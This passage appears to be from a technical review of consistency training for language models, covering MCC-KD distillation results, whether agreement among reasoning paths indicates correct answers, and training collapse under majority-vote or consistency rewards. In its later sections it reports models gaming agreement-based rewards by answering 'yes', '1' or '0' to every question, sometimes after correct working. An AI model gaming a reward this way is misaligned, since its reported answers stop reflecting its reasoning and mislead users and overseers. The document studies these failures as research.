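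A student can improve on unfamiliar benchmarks simply because it has become better at arithmetic. It is robust in a stronger sense if its accuracy drops less when it moves to a benchmark it wasn't trained on. ASDiv and SVAMP allow a rough check, because other students were trained directly on those datasets. Students trained only on GSM8K scored lower than these by an average of 8.3 points with vanilla distillation and 8.1 points with MCC-KD, so the drop was almost the same.

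The commonsense results are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues trained FlanT5-XL and LLaMA-7B on CommonsenseQA and tested them on four other tasks. The largest transfer gain in the study was LLaMA-7B's improvement from 52.77% to 57.43% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. FlanT5-XL rose from 65.74% to 67.05% on the same task. On questions about dates, FlanT5-XL gained 0.4 points and LLaMA-7B gained 2.2.

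On the other two tasks, the students did no better than guessing. In Shuffled Objects, the model has to track who holds which item after a series of swaps and choose from three options, so guessing would score 33.3%. LLaMA-7B rose from 30.53% to 33.33%, only reaching chance, while FlanT5-XL slipped from 30.8% to 30.4%. Coin Flip has two options, and both students stayed below 50% with either method. These four comparisons provide very little evidence about whether reasoning transferred.

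None of the tests reworded a question, added misleading information or involved an adversary trying to cause mistakes. Penalising divergence between a model's outputs on altered prompts addresses these cases more directly. However, *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) leaves open whether lowering such a token-by-token penalty also makes the final answers diverge less.

### When the method works best

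The benefit depended on the variety and number of the teacher's paths. With LLaMA-13B and two paths per question, accuracy on ASDiv and SVAMP rose as the paths shared fewer three-word sequences. In a separate experiment with LLaMA-7B, going from two paths per question to five helped considerably, but going from five to ten helped much less. Chen and colleagues chose five to limit the cost.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the penalty, because more varied paths also give the student more varied text to imitate, which can help without any penalty. For example, in *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025), a method that assigns different paths to different students outperformed training on a single path per question by 24.32% on average. The students were versions of Mistral and Gemma, both newer than the student models in MCC-KD.

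Variety can also make a student's task harder. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*, argue that a teacher gives the student a noisy signal when it solves similar problems in very different ways. They have the teacher follow a small bank of reusable solution outlines, and report the highest average accuracy among the distillation methods they compared on five benchmarks. Their result is compatible with MCC-KD's because they reduce variety across similar problems, not among solutions to the same problem, which is where MCC-KD increases it.

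Chen and colleagues chose penalty weights of 0.01 for mathematics and 0.1 for commonsense after comparing only those two values with LLaMA-13B on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. The lower weight for mathematics fits the earlier argument about students that still make many mistakes, since LLaMA-13B gets about half of GSM8K right and more than three-quarters of CommonsenseQA. But the tasks also differ in the form of their answers, since a CommonsenseQA answer is one of five options and a GSM8K answer is a number that may take several tokens. The best weight for either task could also lie outside the range they tested.

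Chen and colleagues found the marked drop in accuracy at around 80% correct paths in an experiment on ASDiv and SVAMP, where they gave LLaMA-7B two randomly chosen paths per question. Using pairs may make the method more sensitive to mistakes. If errors were independent, both paths in a pair would be correct 81% of the time when 90% of paths are correct, but only 64% of the time when 80% are. In the remaining pairs, the model imitates at least one faulty solution, and the penalty may also pull the answer it gives after a correct path towards the one it gives after a faulty path. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

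More recent work without a penalty suggests that imitating faulty paths can be less harmful than this result implies. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters can improve when they train on model-written paths that all end in wrong answers. These paths often worked better than correct solutions written by people, partly because they were closer to the student model's own style and partly because they contained usable steps. *Hint Tuning* (2026) also finds useful reasoning in paths with wrong answers, but it compares 1,000 unfiltered paths with 421 correct ones, so the amount of training data also differed. A consistency penalty could make faulty paths more harmful, because it acts on the answers, which are the part of these paths known to be wrong. Testing this would require repeating the 80% experiment with and without the penalty.

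### Adding majority voting

If the penalty makes a model's paths agree, voting over several paths should correct fewer errors. Chen and colleagues combined the penalty with voting and tested LLaMA-7B on GSM8K, using five paths per vote.

| Training | Single answer | Vote over five paths | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla distillation | 38.01 | 40.06 | 2.05 |
| MCC-KD | 41.58 | 42.49 | 0.91 |

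Voting still helped the MCC-KD student, but less than half as much as it helped the vanilla student. A single answer from the MCC-KD student was also more accurate than a five-path vote from the vanilla student, which is what training for agreement is meant to achieve. Chen and colleagues caution against comparing these two results directly, since one method works during training and the other during use. The evidence is also slight, because voting gained the vanilla student only about 14 questions and the MCC-KD student 6. The diversity filter may explain part of the difference.

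Voting doesn't always help a distilled student. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023), a vote over 30 paths improved accuracy on CommonsenseQA and another question-answering dataset only when the student had trained on many unfiltered paths per question. In MCC-KD, voting helped even though the teacher's paths had been filtered for correctness, so the benefit probably depends on the task and the student.

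### A less favourable re-run

Lee, Kim and Lee (2024) reran MCC-KD as a baseline for their own method, Mentor-KD. They tested four student models of 80 to 250 million parameters, far smaller than those in the main MCC-KD experiments, on seven tasks. MCC-KD beat vanilla distillation in only 10 of the 28 comparisons.

The results varied by task. On StrategyQA, MCC-KD improved all four students by 0.6 to 2.5 points over vanilla distillation. On CommonsenseQA and the two arithmetic datasets, it did better in half of the comparisons. It did worse in all twelve comparisons on the remaining three tasks: Shuffled Objects, Date Understanding and Last Letter Concatenation, in which the model joins the last letters of several names. The table gives vanilla distillation first and MCC-KD second.

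| Student | Shuffled Objects | Date Understanding | Last Letter Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small (80M) | 39.11 → 38.22 | 81.98 → 77.48 | 48.67 → 28.67 |
| T5-base (250M) | 77.33 → 56.89 | 89.19 → 81.98 | 56.00 → 45.33 |
| FlanT5-small (80M) | 63.11 → 43.11 | 85.59 → 81.98 | 52.67 → 35.33 |
| FlanT5-base (250M) | 84.89 → 69.78 | 86.49 → 85.59 | 53.33 → 46.00 |

Some of these drops in accuracy are too large to be random variation. Shuffled Objects has 225 test questions, so a 20-point drop means 45 more wrong answers. Chen and colleagues used Shuffled Objects only to test transfer, but Lee and colleagues trained student models on it directly, and most of those models scored well above random guessing.

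The penalty itself may not have caused the losses. Lee and colleagues don't state the weight they gave it, and the best weight differed tenfold between the two tasks in the original study. MCC-KD was also a baseline for their own method, which adds training paths and probabilities from a medium-sized model and outperformed MCC-KD in 26 of the 28 comparisons. Researchers often tune a baseline less carefully than the method they propose.

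A more worrying explanation is that the student learned to rely less on its written reasoning. This would especially hurt its performance on Shuffled Objects and Last Letter Concatenation, where the answer depends on carrying every step forward correctly. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation. A test would require running the same tasks with several penalty weights, including zero, while keeping the reasoning paths fixed.

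The MCC-KD scores in a later paper, *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), should not count as separate confirmation of the poor results, because they match those of Lee and colleagues to the second decimal place. With FlanT5-small as the student, the paper lists average scores over four tasks of 48.37% for MCC-KD and 60.70% for its own method. Without the Shuffled Objects task, the gap shrinks from 12.3 points to 2.6.

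Yan and colleagues' method uses the same three-word diversity filter but no penalty. After filtering, it keeps the three paths that most improve the student's prediction of the right answer, compared with seeing the question alone. Together with the MCC-KD ablation, this suggests that choosing good paths may help as much as penalising disagreement between them.

### Current reasoning models

I found no study from 2025 or 2026 that applies the penalty across written reasoning paths in a current reasoning model. Similar losses are still used for other purposes. *BiMind* (2026), for example, combines cross-entropy with a halved symmetric KL to detect false information, but the two predictions it compares come from different output layers of one model. Pres and colleagues include inconsistent reasoning among the problems a consistency objective could address, and cite the preference method of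 Prasad and colleagues as their example.

Most recent work on agreement in reasoning models uses reinforcement learning, including the methods in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*. These methods also change which paths the model writes, so their gains can't substitute for a test of the penalty. *Causal Consistency Regularization* trains for nearly the opposite. It penalises a model when altering the logic of its reasoning doesn't change its answer distribution.

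The 2023 results are hard to extrapolate to newer models. The best MCC-KD student answered fewer than half of the GSM8K questions correctly, while Loo found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly all the problems in the harder MATH-500 correctly. A model that rarely makes mistakes on a benchmark has little to gain from more agreement between its reasoning paths, so a useful new test would need problems on which those paths still reach different answers.

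## Is agreement between reasoning paths evidence that the answer is right?

Training for agreement makes most sense if reasoning paths that agree are usually right. Wang and colleagues argued that we should expect this because correct paths lead to the same answer, while mistaken paths lead to many different ones. Later studies support only the weaker claim that when a model gives different answers to the same question, the right ones tend to be more stable than the wrong ones. On hard questions, models often repeat one wrong answer across nearly all their samples. For example, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1's most common answer to graduate-level science questions was wrong 48% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed.

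These studies all tested models trained without a consistency penalty, so they describe the agreement that such training would start from.

### Five paths and two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model writes five paths that are each right with probability 0.6. If the paths are independent, all five are right with probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078 and all five are wrong with probability 0.4⁵ = 0.010. A unanimous answer is therefore right 88% of the time.

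Now suppose that half the time, all five paths copy one shared draw, which is also right with probability 0.6. The rest of the time they are independent, as before.

| | Always independent | Shared draw half the time |
|---|---|---|
| All five right | 0.078 | 0.339 |
| All five wrong | 0.010 | 0.205 |
| Unanimous answer is right | 88% | 62% |
| Single path is right | 60% | 60% |
| Majority vote is right | 68% | 64% |

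With the shared draw, the paths agree six times as often, but a unanimous answer is barely more reliable than a single path. Adding paths doesn't help. When ten paths agree, their answer is right 98% of the time if they are independent, but 60% of the time with the shared draw. Even if copying happens only one time in ten, the reliability of five unanimous paths falls from 88% to 73%.

Training for agreement can therefore make agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right, because it can make the paths more dependent on each other. Higher accuracy could make up for this, but in the example a single path would have to be right about 84% of the time for a unanimous answer to be as reliable as before.

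The penalty tends to move disagreeing paths towards one confident answer, which makes their answers more dependent on each other. A reward for agreement favours that outcome directly. Chen and colleagues found that voting helped less after MCC-KD training, which is consistent with this pattern but is only weak evidence for it. The penalty does not always increase dependence, because it is also zero when every path leaves the model equally undecided, and the sampled answers then vary as much as before.

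### What makes separate samples agree?

The sampling procedure draws each path separately, so paths don't copy one another, but they share the same question and model. The numbers in the table would be the same if the model always gave a single answer on half of the questions, and that answer was right for 60% of those questions. The samples for any one question would then be independent, but an observer who didn't know which kind of question it was would see them agree more often than independent samples should.

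Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from such preferences. They took batches of samples in which the most common answer was wrong and calculated the share of samples that gave it. They then simulated batches of independent draws, using the model's accuracy on each question and its preferences among the wrong answers, which they estimated from other batches. Comparing the simulated agreement with the observed agreement shows how much the preferences explain.

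For three GPT-4.1 models, they explained 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and 59–78% on AIME, a maths competition with numerical answers. For five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, they explained essentially all of the agreement on both benchmarks.

The unexplained part of the agreement for GPT-4.1 may come from how Ding collected the data. Members of a graduate computer science course, 53 in all, wrote their own prompts, and different prompts could produce different preferences. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary between batches, their simulation more than accounted for the agreement on AIME. They used a single prompt for the open models, so they can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the collection method.

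In most of these tests, the samples behaved much like independent draws from a distribution in which the most likely answer is sometimes wrong. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of which answer the model produces most often, but doesn't show whether that answer is right. The study doesn't identify why the model produces some answers more often than others.

### How reliable is high agreement on hard questions?

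Ding's data contain 265,000 samples, 50 for each question in a batch. Higher agreement tended to accompany more correct answers in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the relationship was never strong. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was always higher on AIME than on GPQA-Diamond.

On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1's samples agreed more often than those of the smaller models, but its correlation between agreement and correctness was the weakest. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, and that answer was right 52% of the time. Its most common answer was right in 48% of all cases, so high-agreement answers were right only about four percentage points more often than its most common answers overall.

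Some of this agreement has little to do with reasoning. When Ding shuffled the answer options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer kept the same content for only 35% of them. A few answer keys may also be wrong, which would make some correct agreement look mistaken. The prompts for the GPT-4.1 samples also did not explicitly ask for step-by-step reasoning. Ding compared both kinds of prompt on GPT-4.1-mini and found that asking for a chain of thought cut the error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%.

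But high agreement can mislead even when models write out their reasoning. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* drew 64 solutions per question from two small models on GPQA-Diamond. Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right on 52.5% of questions where at least 75% of the samples agreed, compared with 33.9% where fewer than half agreed. For Llama-3-8B the figures were 28.6% and 30.4%, so its answers were no more accurate when agreement was high. But Llama's accuracy was close to random guessing, which makes Qwen the more useful test.

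Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This can happen because voting can raise accuracy on one question by more than it lowers it on another. If the right answer makes up 10% of a model's samples and a wrong answer is more common, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 10 percentage points, whereas if the right answer makes up 40% and is the most common, voting can raise accuracy by up to 60.

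The study also measured how certain Qwen was of its answer at the end of each path. Among samples that disagreed with the majority, the median odds in favour of the chosen option over the next best were at least 780 million to one. If two paths favoured opposite answers this strongly, the symmetric KL between them would be about 41, three times the largest value in the earlier table of examples. For the same question, Qwen's right samples were no more likely than its wrong ones to show very high certainty. This is a problem for a penalty on unlabelled paths, because the penalty favours the more confident path whether or not it is right.

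### Do larger models repeat fewer mistakes?

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, which they define as cases where 15 random samples and the answer at temperature 0 all have the same wrong meaning. They counted these errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that can't be detected by checking whether samples agree.

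Tan and colleagues also tested ways of detecting errors, scoring each by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is chance. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a method based on differences in meaning between samples scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The low score follows from the definition of self-consistent errors, which don't differ in meaning between samples. More surprisingly, a classifier trained on the model's internal states also did worse on self-consistent errors, falling from 0.92 to 0.79.

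These were mostly short factual questions, where a repeated error may come from something false the model learned rather than from a faulty reasoning step. The errors also seem partly specific to each model. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Agreement between different models may therefore be better evidence than agreement within one, but different models can also agree on a wrong answer. In Ding's comparison, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 15 GPQA-Diamond questions that both got wrong.

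### The same model with reasoning on and off

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), Althoubi studied how reasoning affects errors by running the same models with their reasoning phase on and off. Comparing reasoning models with other models can't isolate this effect, because the models usually differ in size, data and training as well. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning phase can be switched on or off in the prompt template without changing the weights. With it off, the models still wrote fairly long solutions. On MATH-500, the 8B model averaged about 1,200 tokens with reasoning off and 5,300 with it on, so the comparison is closer to short versus long reasoning than to no reasoning versus some.

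Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode, at a temperature of 0.6. The problems came from three maths benchmarks with open-ended answers (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). MMLU-Pro has ten options per question.

Althoubi then measured how often the wrong answers to one problem coincide. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the collision index is

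C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [ n(n − 1) ], where the sum runs over all wrong answers a.

The index is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random without replacement, give the same answer. Suppose five of eight samples for Henry's trip are wrong: three give 40, one gives 45 and one gives 60. The index is then (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. It would be 0 if all the wrong answers differed and 1 if they were all the same.

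The table gives each result first with reasoning off, then with it on. The "matched" column includes only problems where both modes produced at least two wrong samples. The last column shows the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right.

| Benchmark and model | Collision index | Collision index, matched | Fewer than half right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.374 → 0.457 | 11.4% → 3.4% |
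| MATH-500, 32B | 0.297 → 0.487 | 0.297 → 0.453 | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME, 8B | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.130 → 0.263 | 79.8% → 17.0% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.096 → 0.193 | 0.099 → 0.193 | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC, 8B | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.139 → 0.274 | 30.5% → 6.0% |
| AMC, 32B | 0.163 → 0.594 | Too few problems | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.642 → 0.771 | 47.0% → 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 32B | 0.609 → 0.744 | 0.649 → 0.746 | 38.8% → 27.3% |
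| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.620 → 0.744 | 21.4% → 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.590 → 0.771 | 0.678 → 0.766 | 18.6% → 11.4% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On multiple-choice questions, the options were the same in both modes, so reasoning moved more of the errors onto one of them. Althoubi argues that a preference for certain option positions can't explain the increase, because the weights and the options did not change. This argument rules out a fixed preference, but not one that reasoning strengthens.

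A more serious objection is that models solve more problems with reasoning on, so their remaining errors come from harder problems, which might attract the same wrong answer in either mode. On matched problems, the index still rose in all nine comparisons, by a median of 0.12. But the samples were small, and only three of the nine 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. MATH-500 at 8B had only 21 matched problems, and the increase there shrank from 0.13 to 0.08. The consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single result, although both models come from one family and answered the same problems.

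More collisions should make voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer problems where the spread of errors can decide the vote. When more than half the samples are right, the vote is right however the errors are spread. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Althoubi treats these as the problems where the spread of errors can decide the vote. That count is somewhat too high because it includes problems with no right samples, which voting can't get right.

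On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points with reasoning off and 1.6 points with it on. The gain was smaller with reasoning on because the model made fewer errors, and voting removed about the same share of them in both modes, 32% and 31%. Across four models with reasoning and four without, voting removed an average of 25% of errors in each group.

The collisions still appear to do some harm. On problems where only a minority of samples were right, voting with the 8B model found the right answer 13.0% of the time with reasoning off and 6.7% with it on. The 32B model showed a smaller drop, from 20.1% to 14.9%, but both results come from too few problems to be conclusive. Agreement also predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on. For the 8B model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other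 benchmarks combined. Ding, by contrast, found that asking GPT-4.1-mini for a chain of thought made high agreement more reliable.

Althoubi proposes that reasoning's effect on errors explains why high agreement was such a poor sign that an answer was right in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in that study had no separate reasoning phase. The Qwen3 results also don't show what a consistency penalty would do, because Althoubi varied how the models reasoned, not their training.

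### Do matching wrong answers come from the same mistake?

Two paths can reach the same wrong answer through one shared mistake or through two different ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning*, using 32 solutions to each maths competition problem. One problem was to find the sum of the radii at which a circle with a fixed centre is tangent to a parabola. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. Nine of Qwen3-8B's solutions kept only the radius 9, and four kept only 41. Another six found one radius, also counted its negative, and added the two to get 0.

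To test whether this pattern was general, Liu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compare pairs of wrong solutions. In 94% of 127 problems, pairs with the same wrong answer were more likely to share a fundamental error than pairs with different wrong answers. This doesn't mean that 94% of matching answers came from the same mistake. Gemini probably also saw the final answers, which could have influenced its judgments. But solutions with the same wrong answer also shared more three-word sequences, which can be counted without a model's judgment. The link is probably weaker for multiple-choice questions, because unrelated mistakes can easily lead to the same wrong option when there are only three.

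The consistency penalty does almost nothing to paths that already share a wrong answer, but it may pull paths with different wrong answers towards the same one. A right answer that fewer than half the paths reach could then lose a vote it would have won when the wrong answers were split.

Reinforcement learning can reduce this scatter among wrong answers even when it rewards only correct ones. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The number of questions per batch to which the model gave at least two different wrong answers fell from 182 to as few as 54, partly because the model made fewer mistakes. They then modified DAPO to penalise common wrong answers more heavily than rare ones. The errors stayed more varied, and average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks was 54.1%, compared with 47.8% for unmodified DAPO. Penalising common errors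 is nearly the opposite of rewarding agreement, but it needs labels to identify which answers are wrong.

### Restarting a path partway through

The best evidence that agreement indicates a right answer comes from *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each reasoning path after 75% of its tokens and had the model write the rest again. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four maths and science benchmarks. For GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT maths competition problems, right answers reappeared 87.8% of the time and wrong ones 48.1%. The gap ranged from 7 percentage points for one model on science problems to 60 for another on maths.

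Iwase and colleagues use this difference to improve voting by giving more weight to answers that reappear. Suppose there are two possible answers, a path is right with probability π, and right and wrong answers reappear with probabilities r_C and r_W. If the answer changes after the restart, the original and the new ending give one equal vote to each side, and these cancel out. Only repeated answers affect the result, so with enough paths the right answer wins when π · r_C > (1 − π) · r_W, or equivalently when

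π > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

With GPT-OSS-120B's rates on HMMT, the right answer could win a weighted vote with just over 35% of the paths, compared with more than half in an ordinary vote. This is only a rough guide, because real questions often have more than two possible answers and the rates vary between questions. In practice, the weighted vote nearly matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

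This contrasts with the measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, where certainty about the final answer didn't distinguish right samples from wrong ones. The models differ, but together the results suggest that the useful evidence is how reliably the reasoning leads to an answer, not how certain the model is once it gets there. The consistency penalty compares only the answer distributions at the end of the reasoning.

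Wrong answers can also be stable. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 61.7% of its wrong answers after a restart. The averages include only questions with at least one right and one wrong sample, so they exclude questions where every path makes the same error.

Training for agreement could reduce the advantage that right answers have, because a penalty that doesn't use labels could stabilise both right and wrong answers. If both reappeared 95% of the time, the right answer would again need more than half of the paths, and weighting would add nothing. Measuring how often right and wrong answers reappear before and after consistency training would show whether this happens, but Iwase and colleagues tested only existing models.

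## Why can training for agreement end with one answer to every question?

A model that gives the same answer to every question also gives the same answer across all reasoning paths. It therefore has a symmetric KL of zero and earns the highest possible majority-vote and entropy rewards. No objective that measures only agreement can rank a model that answers everything correctly above this one.

Giving the same answer to every question is one of many ways to reduce the consistency penalty to zero. Ten yes/no questions allow 1,024 combinations of fully confident answers, and each combination has zero penalty if the answer to each question stays the same across paths. One combination is entirely correct, and two are constant (all "yes" or all "no"). Pushing each prediction towards a single class, as Sajjadi and colleagues did for images, doesn't favour any of these combinations over the others.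 The outcome therefore depends on where the model starts and which changes are easiest to make. Raising the probability of "yes" everywhere is easy because it requires no information about the question.

### The penalty with and without labels

The most direct evidence comes from *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, which trained MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images, to give the same answer to two wordings of a question about the same chest X-ray. The model answered only yes or no, so there were no reasoning paths, but the penalty was the same halved symmetric KL divergence as in R-Drop.

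Before training, rewording a question could change the model's answer. For one X-ray, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.9998 (log-odds 8.75) for "Is there pleural effusion?" but 0.35 (log-odds −0.625) for "Is pleural fluid present?", although both ask about fluid around the lungs. On a test set of 158 questions, half with the answer yes and half no, rewording changed the model's answer in 14.6% of cases.

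The researchers first trained the model with the penalty alone. Within one epoch, it was answering yes to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy had dropped to chance. The log-odds for the two wordings were almost equal, so the model would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only changed answers.

The study doesn't explain why the model settled on yes. The penalty tends to move the model towards its more confident answer, which may have contributed. In the example about fluid, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.33 on the confident wording and 1.39 on the other, so it pulls the less confident no towards yes about four times as strongly as it pulls the confident yes towards no. If the model's most confident answers were usually yes, this would have favoured yes across the training set.

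The researchers then added the cross-entropy for both wordings, with the same weight as the penalty, and trained on 500 labelled pairs. They also tested the model on PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays that they hadn't used for training. The table gives each figure before and after training with the combined loss.

| Test set | Changed answers | Mean gap in log-odds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
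| MIMIC-CXR (158 questions) | 14.6% → 4.4% | 1.63 → 0.33 | 84.2% → 82.3% |
| PadChest (250 questions) | 13.6% → 7.8% | 1.08 → 0.35 | 66.4% → 69.4% |

On the first test set, the number of changed answers fell from 23 to 7. The model also got three fewer questions right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On PadChest it got seven or eight more right, which is also a small change. Consistency improved on the new images too, but by less.

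The label term discourages a constant answer by giving it a high loss. When half the correct answers are yes, a model that always gives yes a probability of 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.01 on those questions and 4.6 on the others, an average of 2.3. The best constant prediction is 50–50, which has a cross-entropy of 0.69. A model that can tell the images apart even slightly can get below 0.69, so a constant answer no longer minimises the loss. In preliminary runs, a lower weight on the labels risked partial collapse, while a higher one reduced the gain in consistency. A constant answer is less likely with MCC-KD, because its consistency penalty has a much smaller weight and all its training paths end in the correct answer.

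These results compare a model trained with the combined loss to the original model, so they don't show how much of the improvement in consistency came from the penalty. Training on the labels alone could also have made the answers more stable.

### Majority-vote rewards and the answer 1

Reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward also changes the reasoning a model writes. This training can end the same way, though accuracy often rises first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.

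They trained on three sets of problems and tested the model on recent AIME and AMC competitions. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy was about double its accuracy before training. On 12,000 problems from the MATH collection and 919 older AIME problems, training with the reward worked about as well as training with labels.

On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy initially rose as fast as it did with labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level eventually reached with labels, and then collapsed. The model had seen at most 9,600 problems by the peak, so the decline began before it had gone through the full set once.

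As accuracy fell, agreement jumped to nearly 100%, and the trained model's outputs moved abruptly away from the original model's. After 1,200 steps, the trained model answered 1 to every question. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. The original model started correctly by limiting the square root to multiples of 5 no larger than 44, which leads to the answer 8. The trained model wrote the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1.

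The collapse also happened on MATH, where accuracy fell after more than two epochs, and with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on DAPO.

A developer with a few labelled problems can stop training before accuracy falls. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test set, and Shafayat and colleagues could find that step using 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 labelled problems. Stopping there keeps the most accurate version of the model, but the reward still favours a constant answer if training continues.

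Fixing the target answers in advance removes that incentive. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, stored the winning answers, and rewarded the model for matching them. A model that always answers 1 then earns a reward only on problems whose stored answer is 1. Training remained stable, and the model reached about the same accuracy as with fresh votes. However, a wrong stored answer stays wrong even if the model later learns to solve the problem.

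Choosing easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by how often the original model was right or, without labels, by how much its samples agreed. Neither version collapsed in three epochs (about 1,090 steps), well past the point where accuracy had peaked on the full set. Accuracy came close to that of training with labels on the full set. The researchers caution that longer training could still cause a collapse.

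### Correct working, then zero

In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning disappeared along with the right answers, but a model can also collapse while its reasoning remains sound. This happened when Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. The model's accuracy rose and then collapsed after 500 steps.

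At step 846, one problem was to make a sucrose solution of a given concentration using 100 g of water. The model correctly calculated that this needs 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another problem, it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both solutions received the full reward because all the other samples for those problems also had 0 as their final answer.

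This is closer to the failure a consistency penalty could cause, because a model could avoid the penalty by answering 0 after every path, without changing how it reasons.

Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on a large amount of extra mathematical text, made lasting gains from the reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct became worse at mathematics even as its reward rose.

Rahman and colleagues then fine-tuned the base Llama model on solutions to 43,500 maths problems before training it with the majority-vote reward. The reward improved accuracy when the solutions included detailed reasoning, but not when they contained only the final write-up. Training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the fine-tuning made the gains larger, but only when the solutions included the reasoning. However, the standard runs lasted 496 steps, and Qwen2.5-3B collapsed later than that, so better preparation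 may only delay collapse.

### Why more questions can make training less stable

He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the strength of the KL term, and nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps.

They also tried rewarding the model's confidence in its own text, but some of these rewards failed in other ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole output made the outputs very short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy per token led to repetitive text.

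The timing of the collapse depended on the model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under the majority-vote reward also tended to gain more from training with labels. He et al. therefore suggest using a short run without labels to judge whether a model is worth training with labels.

Their theorem about the majority-vote reward explains how the most common answer to a single question takes over. In an experiment with a reward for low entropy, they trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training made the model more certain without changing whether its most probable answer was right. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

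If training sharpened the distribution of answers to each question separately, however, different questions would still end with different answers, and accuracy would stay near that of a majority vote by the original model. To explain why every question ends with the same answer, a theory has to include some way for training on one question to change the answers to others.

The number of training problems also matters. He and colleagues trained on subsets of DAPO with between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, agreement rose while accuracy fell. They found the same pattern when they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds.

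The number of training steps was fixed, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the set of 32 but only about 38 times in the set of 512. Repeating a few problems was therefore safer than training on a wider range. He et al. suggest that the model can adapt to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. Training on 512 problems moved its outputs about twice as far from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, as training on 32 did. Training on 32 problems didn't cause a collapse even when almost all the majority votes were wrong.

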